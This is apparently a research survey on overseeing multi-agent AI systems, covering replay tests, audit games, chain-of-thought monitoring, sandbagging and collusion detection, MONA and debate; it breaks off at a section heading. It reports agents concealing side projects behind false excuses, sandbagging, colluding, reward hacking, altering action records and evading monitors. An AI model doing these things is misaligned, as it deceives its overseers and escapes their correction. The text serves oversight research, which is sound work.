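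The second test matters because an agent that hands over its calls only because the orchestrator ordered it to is not making a sacrifice. Some evidence suggests that models respond to the source of a message as well as its content. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which a model explicitly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claim seemed to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when the same words seemed to come from its own reasoning.

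The first test has to change what A believes about B's need. If the overseer gives B more calls without telling A, a helpful A will still give its own calls to B, and the overseer may wrongly conclude that A's shortfall had nothing to do with B's need.

To find which part caused a malfunction, the overseer can replay the task, changing one part at a time. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, does this with the model, its instructions and its tools. If A does well with a repaired tool and the same instructions, the tool was probably at fault. When the replays can't isolate a cause, the system labels it "unknown" instead of picking the most likely one, which avoids training the model to compensate for a broken tool.

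### Comparing with an unchanged replay

An agent may do better the second time even if the overseer changes nothing. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured this in a simulated online shop where agents handled refunds, orders and stock.

1. Another model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action.
2. The simulator returns to the state just before that step and carries out the replacement.
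3. The original agent continues on its own, five times.
4. The agent also continues five times after repeating its original action.
5. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models tested on 62 failures, at 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. When the researchers returned to a random step and repeated the original action instead of correcting it, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Someone who saw only a successful replay would therefore often have credited a correction that wasn't needed.

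The same comparison works for a possible sacrifice. Suppose A falls short in all five replays where B needs help and in none of the five where B doesn't. If B's need made no difference, the chance of all five shortfalls being in the first group would be one in 252. That result would be strong evidence that A responded to B's need, though on its own it wouldn't rule out a bug that B's request triggers. CREDIT's matched cases served a related purpose in training, but here the comparison tests a decision A has already made.

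This test can need far fewer runs than the replays that measure credit, because A's choice should change sharply with B's need, whereas the team's result changes only a little. The overseer can also stop each replay as soon as A has given away its calls or answered its question. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) similarly keeps the run up to the decision fixed and compares the agent's responses to the original and edited contexts, because a full rerun takes more compute and its later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons.

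A successful correction doesn't always show where the trouble began. In an example from Canale and Soulis, an agent skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy would fix the run, and so would correcting the refund. An overseer who wants to know whether the agent failed on purpose learns more from making it read the policy, because that fix suggests the agent would have issued the right refund if it had known the policy.

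### Chance and hidden state

Replays are least reliable for faults that come and go. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, then compared restored runs with the original. A fixed program chose the actions, so none of the variation came from a language model. The saved copies were identical in every recorded detail, but the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20%. The copies left out the position in the random number sequence that determined the failures. When they saved that position too, every restored run matched.

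Only a step-by-step comparison with the original run exposed the problem. Comparing the restored copies with one another would have missed it, because they all started from the same wrong position and so agreed. Checking the final result would also have missed it, because that result never differed from the original. Chen and colleagues therefore advise treating any system as having hidden state unless someone has shown that its records are complete or that its random parts can be drawn again.

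An unrecorded random fault can make agent A's failure look like a sacrifice. Suppose A's tool failed by chance in the original run but works in the replay, where B no longer needs help. A now does well, and the overseer may think the change in B's need is the reason. In the worked example, if a malfunction had only a 0.20 chance of recurring, the probability of malfunction after a good result in the replay would be 15% instead of 2%. The overseer could catch this mistake by replaying the run with B's need unchanged, because A would usually do well there too.

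This problem may grow as agents improve. Canale and Soulis tried to collect repeatable failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, which passed 92% of their tasks on the first attempt. In 210 attempts, they found only three failures that it repeated in most fresh tries. When they replayed those three, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time without any correction. If stronger agents fail mostly by chance, a shortfall that disappears in a replay will be weaker evidence of whether the agent chose it.

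### Actions that can't be undone, and agents that notice

Canale and Soulis could restore their shop because it was a simulation. In a real one, replaying a refund would pay the customer twice, and an email can't be unsent. An overseer would need to replay such actions in a copy of the environment, where they have no outside effect, and the copy may differ from the original in ways that matter.

The overseer must also restore the environment to a point before the agent's action changed anything. If A reads that B needs no help when B already has A's 40 calls, the replay tests a situation that could never have arisen. Pakhomov and Nijkamp raise this problem for any edited history that no longer matches the state of the environment.

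The computing power that replays require limits how many decisions an overseer can check. The failed runs in ReplayRCA averaged 66 steps, and testing each correction took five continuations of the run, plus five more for comparison. The agents were all small models, and Canale and Soulis estimate that continuing with a leading model would take 10 to 100 times as much computing power per correction. In a swarm of 300 subagents, an overseer would probably have to replay only the cases that remain most uncertain after reading the log.

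Asking a model to imagine the replay would take less computation than running it, but Lu and colleagues found such predictions unreliable when they asked models what a team would do without one agent. The original agent may also be unavailable. Companies often update or withdraw models that run on their own servers, and a new version might make a different choice from the same history.

An agent may also notice the test, because an edited history can contain small inconsistencies, such as a teammate that asked for help earlier and now claims to have plenty of calls. Xu and Gao's classifier recognised inserted errors from their wording alone, so a capable agent might recognise an inserted message too. Comparing with an unchanged replay doesn't fully solve this, because only the edited history contains anything to notice.

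A malfunctioning agent that notices a test still can't repair its tool, but an agent that chose its shortfall for hidden reasons can respond to the test by doing well. Its shortfall would then disappear when B needs no help, as a sacrifice would. If such an agent in the worked example had a 0.10 chance of falling short again instead of 0.90, a good result in the replay would leave the probability of concealment at about 5%, close to its value before the replay, instead of lowering it to 0.6%.

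## Telling sacrifice from concealment

An overseer who has established that agent A scored 0.3 on purpose still has to find out what A did with its search calls and why. A's own account may be false. Four cases need different responses.

| Case | What A does | What A reports |
|---|---|---|
| Open sacrifice | Gives B 40 calls under a standing rule that permits it | The transfer and the reason for it |
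| Hidden help | Gives B 40 calls to help the team | That sources were thin |
| Hidden side project | Spends 40 calls on a project that nobody with authority has approved | That sources were thin |
| False excuse | Leaves 40 calls unused so that nobody learns how well it can search | That it held back to help the team |

The people who run the system should welcome open sacrifices and try to stop side projects and false excuses. Hidden help is harder to judge, because it benefits the team as much as an open sacrifice does.

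### Whether to tolerate hidden help

When A hides its help, nobody can correct its mistakes. Suppose A believes that B uses extra calls well 90% of the time, but the true figure is 20%. A transfer breaks even at about 29%, so each one lowers the team's chance of success by 0.03. A will keep making these transfers because nobody who knows B better can see them.

Helpers who hide their transfers also make a false report weaker evidence of a side project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. Suppose ten agents in a swarm are hiding a side project. If helpers always report their transfers, any agent with missing calls and a false report must be one of those ten. If 30 helpers also hide their transfers, only a quarter of the false reports come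 from agents with a side project.

The best case for tolerating hidden help assumes a poor overseer. An overseer that penalizes every low local score will respond to an open report by retraining A to keep its calls, and the team's chance of success will fall from 0.75 back to 0.50. A preserves the gain by hiding the transfer. Reports also take time to read. If 300 subagents each make ten small trade-offs, the overseer gets 3,000 reports, most of them about trades that hardly matter.

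Reading reports takes time, which is a good reason to let agents stay silent about small transfers, as long as the log records them. It doesn't justify a false statement about thin sources, since a true one would take A no more effort. The argument from poor oversight is stronger, because the lost gain is real. But accepting it would let A decide when its overseer is too unreliable to be told the truth, and an agent with a side project could reach the same conclusion. It would be better for the overseer to stop marking down authorised sacrifices, so that A has no reason to hide them.

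### When the excuse is free

Agents that report sacrifices openly need an overseer who sometimes believes them. This creates a problem:

1. The overseer accepts "it was for the team" whenever an agent gives it as the reason for a poor result.
2. An agent loses nothing by saying it.
3. An agent with something to hide does better if the overseer accepts its poor result than if the overseer investigates.
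4. Agents with something to hide will therefore say it too.
5. The statement then tells the overseer nothing about which agents made a sacrifice.

Suppose 100 agents deliberately fall short on their own tasks, and 90 of them do it to help the team. If only those 90 say that they acted for the team, the overseer can believe them all. If all 100 say it, the overseer should still put the chance that any one of them made a real sacrifice at 90%.

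The fourth step is too strong for some agents, since a model trained to be honest may admit what it did. But even if no agent plans to deceive, training that rewards agents whose excuses the overseer accepts will make those excuses more common.

Rejecting every claim that an agent failed its own task to help the team would also be a mistake, because honest helpers would have no safe way to report a sacrifice and more reason to hide it. The overseer has to deter false claims, for instance by checking some cases and penalising agents that lied.

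### A small audit game

Suppose an agent gains 1 by hiding something if nobody checks, loses 4 if the overseer catches it, and gets 0 if it is open. The overseer checks a randomly chosen share p of cases, and every check finds the truth. The agent's expected gain from hiding is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p

The expected gain from hiding is zero when p = 1/5, and negative once the overseer checks more than one case in five. In general, for a gain of g and a penalty of c, the threshold is g/(g + c).

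If the overseer also deducts 0.5 from agents that openly report a sacrifice, hiding is the better choice until 1 − 5p falls below −0.5. The overseer then has to check more than 30% of cases, up from 20% when honest reports go unpunished.

The overseer should also commit to a rate of checking in advance. Suppose each check uses 1 unit of the overseer's resources, catching a hidden act saves 20 units, and agents benefit from hiding only when fewer than 20% of cases are checked. An overseer who decides case by case will check only if it thinks more than 5% of agents are hiding something. If none are, it stops checking, and agents benefit from hiding again. In the only stable outcome, agents hide 5% of the time and the overseer checks 20% of cases, losing an average of 1 unit per case to checks and missed acts combined. By committing to check 21% of cases, the overseer could deter hiding altogether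 and use only 0.21 units per case.

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, set out a more general version of the problem, in which agents choose their behaviour knowing which test they face and the overseer picks the test that does best in the worst case. They note that this is hard to solve, and may have no solution unless something limits how far agents can manipulate what the overseer sees.

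### Checks that miss and penalties that don't deter

If a check finds a hidden act with probability d, the expected gain from hiding becomes 1 − 5pd. When d is one half, the overseer must check more than 40% of cases to make that gain negative. When d is below one fifth, the gain stays positive even if the overseer checks every case.

Overseers seldom know d. AISI revised its monitor for cheating several times and tested it on examples that people had identified by hand, but still treats the resulting count as a lower bound. Such a test measures how well the monitor finds known kinds of cheating.

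False accusations also matter. Suppose one chosen shortfall in 100 hides something, and a check finds every hidden act but also wrongly accuses 5% of the other agents. Among 10,000 cases, the overseer would make 100 correct accusations and 495 false ones, so most penalties based on these checks would fall on agents that had done nothing wrong. An overseer can reduce these errors by following a quick check with a more careful one. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's system, which has four automated layers, from classifiers that read a model's internal activity to an automated investigation, followed by a human response.

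The game also assumes agents respond to penalties. In Malenfant's scripted test, GPT-5.6 Sol never gave up reward to protect its partner, while Claude Fable 5 nearly always did, so a penalty on an agent's own score might deter Sol but hardly affect Fable. Some volunteers in the Hugging Face incident thought they had already failed, so they had little to lose from a penalty.

An agent that acts for a group may also count the group's gain as its own. If hiding a side project gains each of ten peers 1 point, and the agent values this as much as gaining 10 points itself, a penalty of 4 points deters it only if the overseer checks more than 10/14 (71%) of cases. Agents that readily sacrifice for their group are therefore among the hardest to deter by penalizing their own scores.

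### Evidence that is hard to fake

An agent that waits for the team's result before explaining itself can choose an explanation that fits. In the running example, the team succeeds 40% of the time even when A's 40 calls don't help it. If A uses them on a side project and claims a sacrifice only after the team succeeds, its claim will look plausible each time. If A must record who will get the calls and for what purpose before transferring them, reviewers can check its later claim against that record. A should not be able to edit the record, since METR found transcripts in which agents had altered the record of their actions. Recording a reason beforehand doesn't show that the act was permitted. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote down their reasons before risking their runs for a project that nobody had authorised.

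The overseer can also question A and B separately. Suppose that on some detail, such as when the calls arrived, a false account from A would match B's only one time in ten, while a true account would always match. Agreement on that detail is then ten times as likely if A's account is true as if it is false. Agreement on two such details, if they are independent, is 100 times as likely. The calculation fails if A and B could agree on a story beforehand. It may also fail if they are copies of one model, because both could invent the same plausible story without communicating. Disagreement is easier to interpret. If B says it never received the calls, at least one account is wrong, and the log may show which.

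If A really helped, the benefit should be detectable. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion, measures regret, which is how far a group of agents fell short of what it could have achieved by pursuing the team's objective. In the running example, the best available choice gives the team a 0.75 chance of success. If A spends its 40 calls on a side project, the chance falls to 0.40, so the regret is 0.35.

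An honest transfer that B wastes has the same regret as concealment, so the overseer needs B's search log to tell them apart. If B ran 40 extra searches on its own question, A's claim that it helped B is credible even if the team failed. If B received nothing, A's claim is false or something blocked the transfer. *Colosseum* also adds a secret channel between agents and measures how their behaviour changes, which can show whether they would use it against the team.

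### How far to trust visible reasoning

If A writes in its chain of thought that it will blame thin sources to cover up a side project, the overseer has very strong evidence of concealment. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read this reasoning do better than monitors that see only actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

How much a monitor gains from reading an agent's reasoning varies by model. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which agents tried to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the monitor's detection rate by over 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be because the monitor saw only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning, or because it already caught Sonnet very often and had little room to improve. Both models date from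 2025.

Overseers have less reason for confidence with newer models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what their reasoning revealed. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

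*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best model tested earlier could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

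Deciding to give B 40 calls takes much less thought than solving a 40-minute maths problem. A capable agent could make that decision, or decide to start a side project, without writing down its reason. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore weak evidence that A is hiding nothing, though an admission is still strong evidence that A is hiding something.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study at OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) measured how well models reason without writing and how well they control their written reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training also reasoned better without writing, and some architecture changes improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models can increase control over written reasoning. They call both measures imperfect,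 but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

Overseers can make this worse by penalising A for what it writes in its reasoning, because A may learn to write something else and act as before. It is safer to penalise A for what it did. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that training a model on how its reasoning looks could make that reasoning a less faithful guide to its decisions. Even repeatedly fixing the problems that monitors find could have this effect over several rounds of training.

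Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. This stage uses no monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy one. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had made harder to monitor, but these models were built for testing.

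Readable reasoning alone isn't enough. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm. If each condition held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 77% of the time.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

Researchers call it "sandbagging" when a model conceals how capable it is by doing badly on purpose. They mostly worry about models that hide dangerous abilities from their developers, but an overseer who suspects that an agent's excuse is false also has to find out whether the agent could have done better.

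*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well investigators can detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team trained five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, while the other three could do the tests normally but had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. A second team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It identified one, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three harmless models.

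The investigators then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on one correct example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. So if agent A answers well after seeing a worked example, it may have been holding back, or it may have learned from the example. The study involved one team of investigators and a handful of models, so it doesn't give a general error rate.

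Taylor was personally more favourable about current oversight in May 2026, saying that AI systems that deliberately do bad things can usually be caught, for example through their reasoning or because they admit it. This is compatible with the game's result, because the sandbaggers had learned to underperform directly from training and so did not need to reason about it. But AISI's findings in December weaken the part of Taylor's view that relies on visible reasoning.

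The pattern of an agent's results can also show that it underperformed deliberately. A model that lacks ability will rarely fail easy items while passing hard ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied this idea to a safety benchmark, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of 171 models that were not underperforming deliberately. The test caught 28 of 31 runs in which models underperformed on selected items, but only 11 of 31 in which they underperformed evenly across items. An agent that falls short only when a teammate needs its search calls might also produce an uneven pattern, so the test could flag an agent that was helping its team.

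A score far below chance would be stronger evidence of deliberate failure. Someone who guesses the answers to 40 yes-or-no questions will get ten or fewer right only about once in 900 attempts, so a score that low suggests that the test-taker knows the answers and is avoiding them. Clinicians use this principle to identify patients who exaggerate their symptoms. However, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small language models told to underperform did not avoid the correct answers this way.

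Asking the model directly can produce false confessions. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested several ordinary models with 11 questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly answered yes to three and Llama 3.1 8B to six, while three other models correctly denied sandbagging every time.

Some research on sandbagging relies on visible reasoning. *Propensities Please* (2026) counts an answer as sandbagged only if it is wrong and a second model, after reading the full transcript including the reasoning, judges that the error was deliberate. This sensibly avoids counting honest mistakes, but the count will be too low if a model can underperform deliberately without writing down its intention.

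### Detecting collusion between agents

A hidden side project usually involves several agents. Rose and colleagues say that a group colludes if its members communicate and this leads them to harm other agents or people outside the group. The people who run the system decide what counts as harm. Under this definition, A's hidden help to B would not be collusion, although it would be concealment. Rose and colleagues considered requiring proof that the messages caused the harmful acts, but dropped the requirement because such proof often needs a replay that nobody can run.

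They also write that collusion left no agent worse off in the Hugging Face incident, which overlooks the volunteers.

Collusion may leave little trace in what agents write. In one setting where agents colluded without being told to, the transcripts of only 2 of 229 collusive episodes mentioned the coordination. Rose and colleagues therefore used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and combined the results across agents. They scored each detector by how reliably it ranked collusive runs above honest ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on committee discussions scored 0.99 to 1.00 on a card game in which agents signalled secretly. The probes worked less well when agents colluded without instructions.

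Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that in most tests of collusion probes, every colluding agent has received a secret instruction to collude and no honest agent has, so a probe may detect the instruction instead of the decision. They ran committees of three to eight agents that discussed two options and then voted. Some agents received the instruction and refused it, and others coordinated privately for an honest reason.

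Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt a published detector and tested it on these groups. It flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of the agents that refused, 76% of the honest coordinators and 19% of the agents with no special instructions. An overseer who used it to look for side projects would also accuse most of the agents that had agreed privately to help their team.

Other detectors did better. The table shows how many collusion attempts each one caught before the vote, at a threshold that raised false alarms in 1% of the other groups. The last column applies each detector's catch rate to the audit game, with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4.

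| Detector | Attempts caught | Share of cases to check before hiding stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructed colluders, with refusers and honest coordinators as contrast | 86% | 23% |
| Probe trained on agents' own decisions to join or refuse | 45% | 44% |
| Best language model reading the public discussion | 25% | 80% |
| Classifier that tracks which option each agent supports in public | 5% | Checking every case isn't enough |

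The 86% is less impressive than it looks. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction from the text the model had read, the probe's score for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. They also tested the probe on agents that had learned a collusive goal through training, without an instruction. It still ranked them almost perfectly, at 0.995, but its old threshold also flagged 21% of groups whose agents had been trained on honest replies.

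The probe trained on agents' own decisions comes closer to what an overseer needs, because it compares agents that received the same instruction but chose differently. Its worst false alarms came from honest coordinators, because it responded more to private agreement than to secret intent. It might also flag A and B if they agreed privately on a transfer.

Mohsin and Rahman describe the 5% as a ceiling on what anyone could learn from public discussion, because in 57% of attempts no colluder had argued for the group's preferred option before the vote. But a language model caught 25% from the same discussions, so their wording must contain some evidence that the agents' stated positions do not.

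Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, look for concepts in a model's internal activity. In 86% of colluding agents, they found concepts of misrepresentation, concealment or remorse before the agent replied. Their detector needs no labelled examples, and in 99% of the runs where it detected collusion, it correctly separated the colluding pair from the other agents. But it can't identify which of the two groups is colluding, so the overseer needs other evidence before accusing anyone.

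An overseer who tests a group after every message will eventually get a false alarm by chance. In the method Rose and colleagues describe to limit this, the overseer calculates how much more likely each new observation is under collusion than under honest behaviour, and multiplies these ratios together. If the overseer raises an alarm only when the product reaches 1/α, the chance of ever accusing an honest group is at most α, however long the run lasts. For a 1% limit, the product has to reach 100. The guarantee depends on knowing how honest agents behave, which can change with the task. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committee votes and code review, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced false alarm rates of 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other.

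Agents may also behave differently when told about the detector. One version of Mohsin and Rahman's monitor caught 87% of attempts normally, 71% when the agents were told it was reading their internal activity, and 55% when the colluders were also told to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. These agents were only prompted, not trained against the monitor, so the audit game's assumption of a fixed detection rate may be too optimistic.

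Probes can also miss collusion that is easy to see. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50, no better than chance, on another group's recordings, in which agents colluded openly without being told to. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.89.

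## Oversight methods that look beyond the single agent

Researchers in scalable oversight study how a weaker or busier overseer can supervise systems that do more than it can check directly. They designed most of their methods for models that might be wrong or dishonest, so these methods don't easily handle an agent that does badly at its own task for a good reason. A useful test is agent A's transfer of 40 search calls to agent B, which lowers A's score from 0.9 to 0.3 but raises the team's chance of success from 0.50 to 0.75. A method permits the transfer if it allows or rewards it, forbids the transfer if A does better under the method by keeping the calls, and misses the transfer if it cannot represent the choice.

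### Judging steps or results

An overseer who judges results gives one score when the task ends. Scoring A on the team's result permits the transfer, but the gain takes many tasks to show. An overseer who judges steps scores each action, which gives far more information per task. Yang and colleagues point out that the models built to score steps had covered only single-agent reasoning. Those models also treat every step in a correct solution as good, but a successful team run may contain useless messages.

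*Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) extended step scores to teams of three agents. A separate model, the "coach", rates each action from 0 to 10 after reading the agent's role, what it had seen, its action and its tools' output. If the last agent in a data-science team fails because a file is missing, the coach can mark down the earlier agent that should have saved the file. A score based on each agent's step alone would penalize the agent that reported the error.

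With this training, a team built on the small Qwen3-4B model went from 49.2% to 66.7% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the data-science team's success rate rose by 16.7 percentage points. These gains are probably overstated. The mathematics test had only 30 problems and the data-science test only six tasks, and the figures come from the best of many checkpoints, which was chosen by its results on those same tests.

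The coach was also biased toward tasks that involve predicting a number, scoring them 0.51 to 1.80 points higher than tasks that involve choosing a category. Late in training, success on category tasks fell from 56.2% back to 43.8%, while success on number tasks stayed at 87.5%. Li, Ren and Yan suspect that the agents learned to exploit this bias. The coach rated each action in isolation, so it couldn't detect the pattern in its own scores.

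Such a coach could recognise A's transfer as sensible, because it would see B's request in what A had read. Its judgment would depend largely on how the developers described A's role. Giving away 40 calls looks like neglect if the role is to answer one question, but like good work if it is to help the team answer the user. A small bias could matter too, since agents would probably learn to keep their calls if the coach always marked thin answers a point too low.

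### Approval before anyone knows the outcome

An overseer who judges steps can wait to see what each step led to, or can judge it in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue for judging in advance. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. When an agent takes action a in situation s, it learns to maximise only

r(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

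Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also add the rewards from every later step. MONA leaves these out, so the agent is short-sighted and any foresight has to come from the overseer.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step tricks, such as disabling a sensor now to collect an undeserved reward later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later situations and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current ones, including the overseer's current approval.

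In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming task and then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and programs that passed them but failed better tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on the better ones, although both versions received the same rewards for each step. In another experiment, an agent in a small grid had to push one box into a hole, but could score twice if it first blocked the camera that watched the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, using the original project's data, that 91.5% of ordinary runs ended in this cheating, while none of the MONA runs did and 99.9% of them completed the task as intended.

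MONA suits A's transfer well. The transfer lowers A's own score only several steps later, when A hands in its thin answer, and a short-sighted agent doesn't count that later loss. A's decision therefore depends only on the overseer's approval. If the overseer sets its approval equal to the gain it expects for the team, A learns to make the transfer whenever the overseer estimates that q, the chance that B will use the calls well, is above the break-even point of 2/7.

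Under this method, A also learns not to make good sacrifices that the overseer can't recognise. If A has read B's notes and knows that B uses extra calls well nine times in ten, but the overseer puts q at 0.2, the approval is −0.03 and A learns to keep its calls. Farquhar and colleagues accept this kind of drawback. Their example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which top players at first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would find such a move very hard to learn. They allow the agent to explain its plan before the overseer decides, so A could pass on what it knows about B. But A could also use the explanation to mislead the overseer, and MONA doesn't protect against a trick that needs only one step.

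Approval also has to stay independent of an action's actual results. In a third experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. When the researchers based approval on outcomes, by having a frozen copy of the model finish each case and scoring its decision, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. The kind of replay credit Chen and colleagues calculate would have the same weakness if used as approval, because it comes from letting the rest of the team finish the task. Training A on it could teach A to influence B in ways that no overseer would notice. An overseer can still use replays to investigate a finished run or to find out how reliable B is.

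Good approval is hard to automate. Heath replaced the exact approval with classifiers trained to predict good and bad behaviour. None of the agents cheated, but in the best of these runs they did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained them for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the result may mostly reflect too little training. It also shows that agents can look safe because they get almost nothing done.

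### Debating whether A was right

If A explains its transfer and nobody argues the other side, the overseer is badly placed to judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* discusses experiments on this problem.

The 2026 paper reports that judges in those experiments were less accurate when a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time than when two models argued for opposing answers. When the single advocate was a person, many of the judges' errors arose because the advocate obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate over A's transfer, an opponent could point out that B already had plenty of calls.

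According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), debate between two perfect players can in theory let a judge with limited computing time settle any question in PSPACE, a class of problems thought to extend far beyond what the judge could solve alone. Real debaters and judges fall well short of this.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model as both solver and critic on competition-style maths problems. One copy writes a solution, and another criticises it. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether the answer is right. The solver's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r.

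Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments that seemed to come from the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained the solver on the true answers. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but accuracy also held up afterwards, which matters because an overseer without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

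The critic also learned bad habits. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. By the end of training it rarely conceded, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It also invented quotations when the researchers deliberately weakened the judge.

A critic with these rewards would argue just as hard against A's transfer if the transfer were a good one, so the judge would need facts it could check. It can confirm from a log that B had two calls left, but it will find it harder to confirm that B's question mattered more than A's. Debate can therefore permit a good sacrifice when the case for it rests on facts the judge can check. If a broken tool would have left the same log, neither debater can supply the evidence needed to tell a fault from a sacrifice. Kenton and colleagues tested only maths, where every problem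 has a right answer, and they say the most critical remaining step is to extend the work to less clear-cut questions.

A dishonest debater may also build an argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a newer design, prover-estimator debate, in which an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one, under certain stability assumptions. The paper warns that honest debaters can still disclose information through the transcript. If the debaters belonged to a side project, they might use a debate about A to pass messages to each other.

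### Checking the parts and how they fit

Recursive schemes break up the overseer's own question. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by combining answers to easier ones, and a model then learns from the combined answers. In recursive reward modelling, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it, models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, which can then help with harder judgements.

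To evaluate A's transfer, one helper might check how well A answered its question, a second whether B used the 40 calls, and a third how much each question mattered to the final report. A higher level would combine their findings. The first helper, which sees only A's answer, would report a failure, so the scheme permits a good sacrifice only if somebody asks about B. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that some tasks don't split cleanly and that subtasks can lose the context they need.

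Splitting the work without checking how the parts fit together can do harm. *VReAct* (2026), which presents a design for agents that verify their work in layers, reports a pilot in which adding a planning stage made results worse when no later stage tested the combined result. It also warns that a checker running on the same model as the agent shares the agent's blind spots. Such a checker might accept a poor reason for a transfer because it would have made the same mistake.

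Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, built a recursive scheme into the training of a single model. When one copy of the model, the parent, delegates a subtask to another, the child, it first writes a list of weighted success criteria. It can't change the list once the child starts work. The child's score is

s = g × Σ wⱼcⱼ

where cⱼ is how well the child met criterion j and wⱼ is that criterion's weight. The term g is 1 if the child completed the subtask and 0 if it didn't. To learn to write good criteria, the parent gets several attempts at the same subtask, with a judge's verdict on each, and earns more if its criteria rank the successes above the failures. The parent also earns a reward for how it divided the work. When the whole task succeeds, each delegation earns credit for the share of the final pieces of work that it covered.

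On a set of text games in which agents share one world, a small model trained this way succeeded 65.07% of the time, compared with 51.93% for an earlier recursive method. It also needed about a quarter as many calls to an outside judge. When the parent hadn't learned to write good criteria, the success rate was 51.10%. Training the parent to write them added 9.16 points, and the reward for dividing the work added another 4.81.

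This scheme would give no reward for most sacrifices like A's. A's reward depends on criteria that the parent wrote before anyone knew B would need help. If A gave away so many calls that it couldn't finish, g would be 0 and A would earn nothing, even if the team succeeded. The reward for dividing the work wouldn't help, because it counts every final piece equally, whatever each contributed. A parent could add a criterion requiring A to hand over up to 40 calls if B has a good use for them, but the parent would have to foresee the need.

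### A limit on how often choices go wrong

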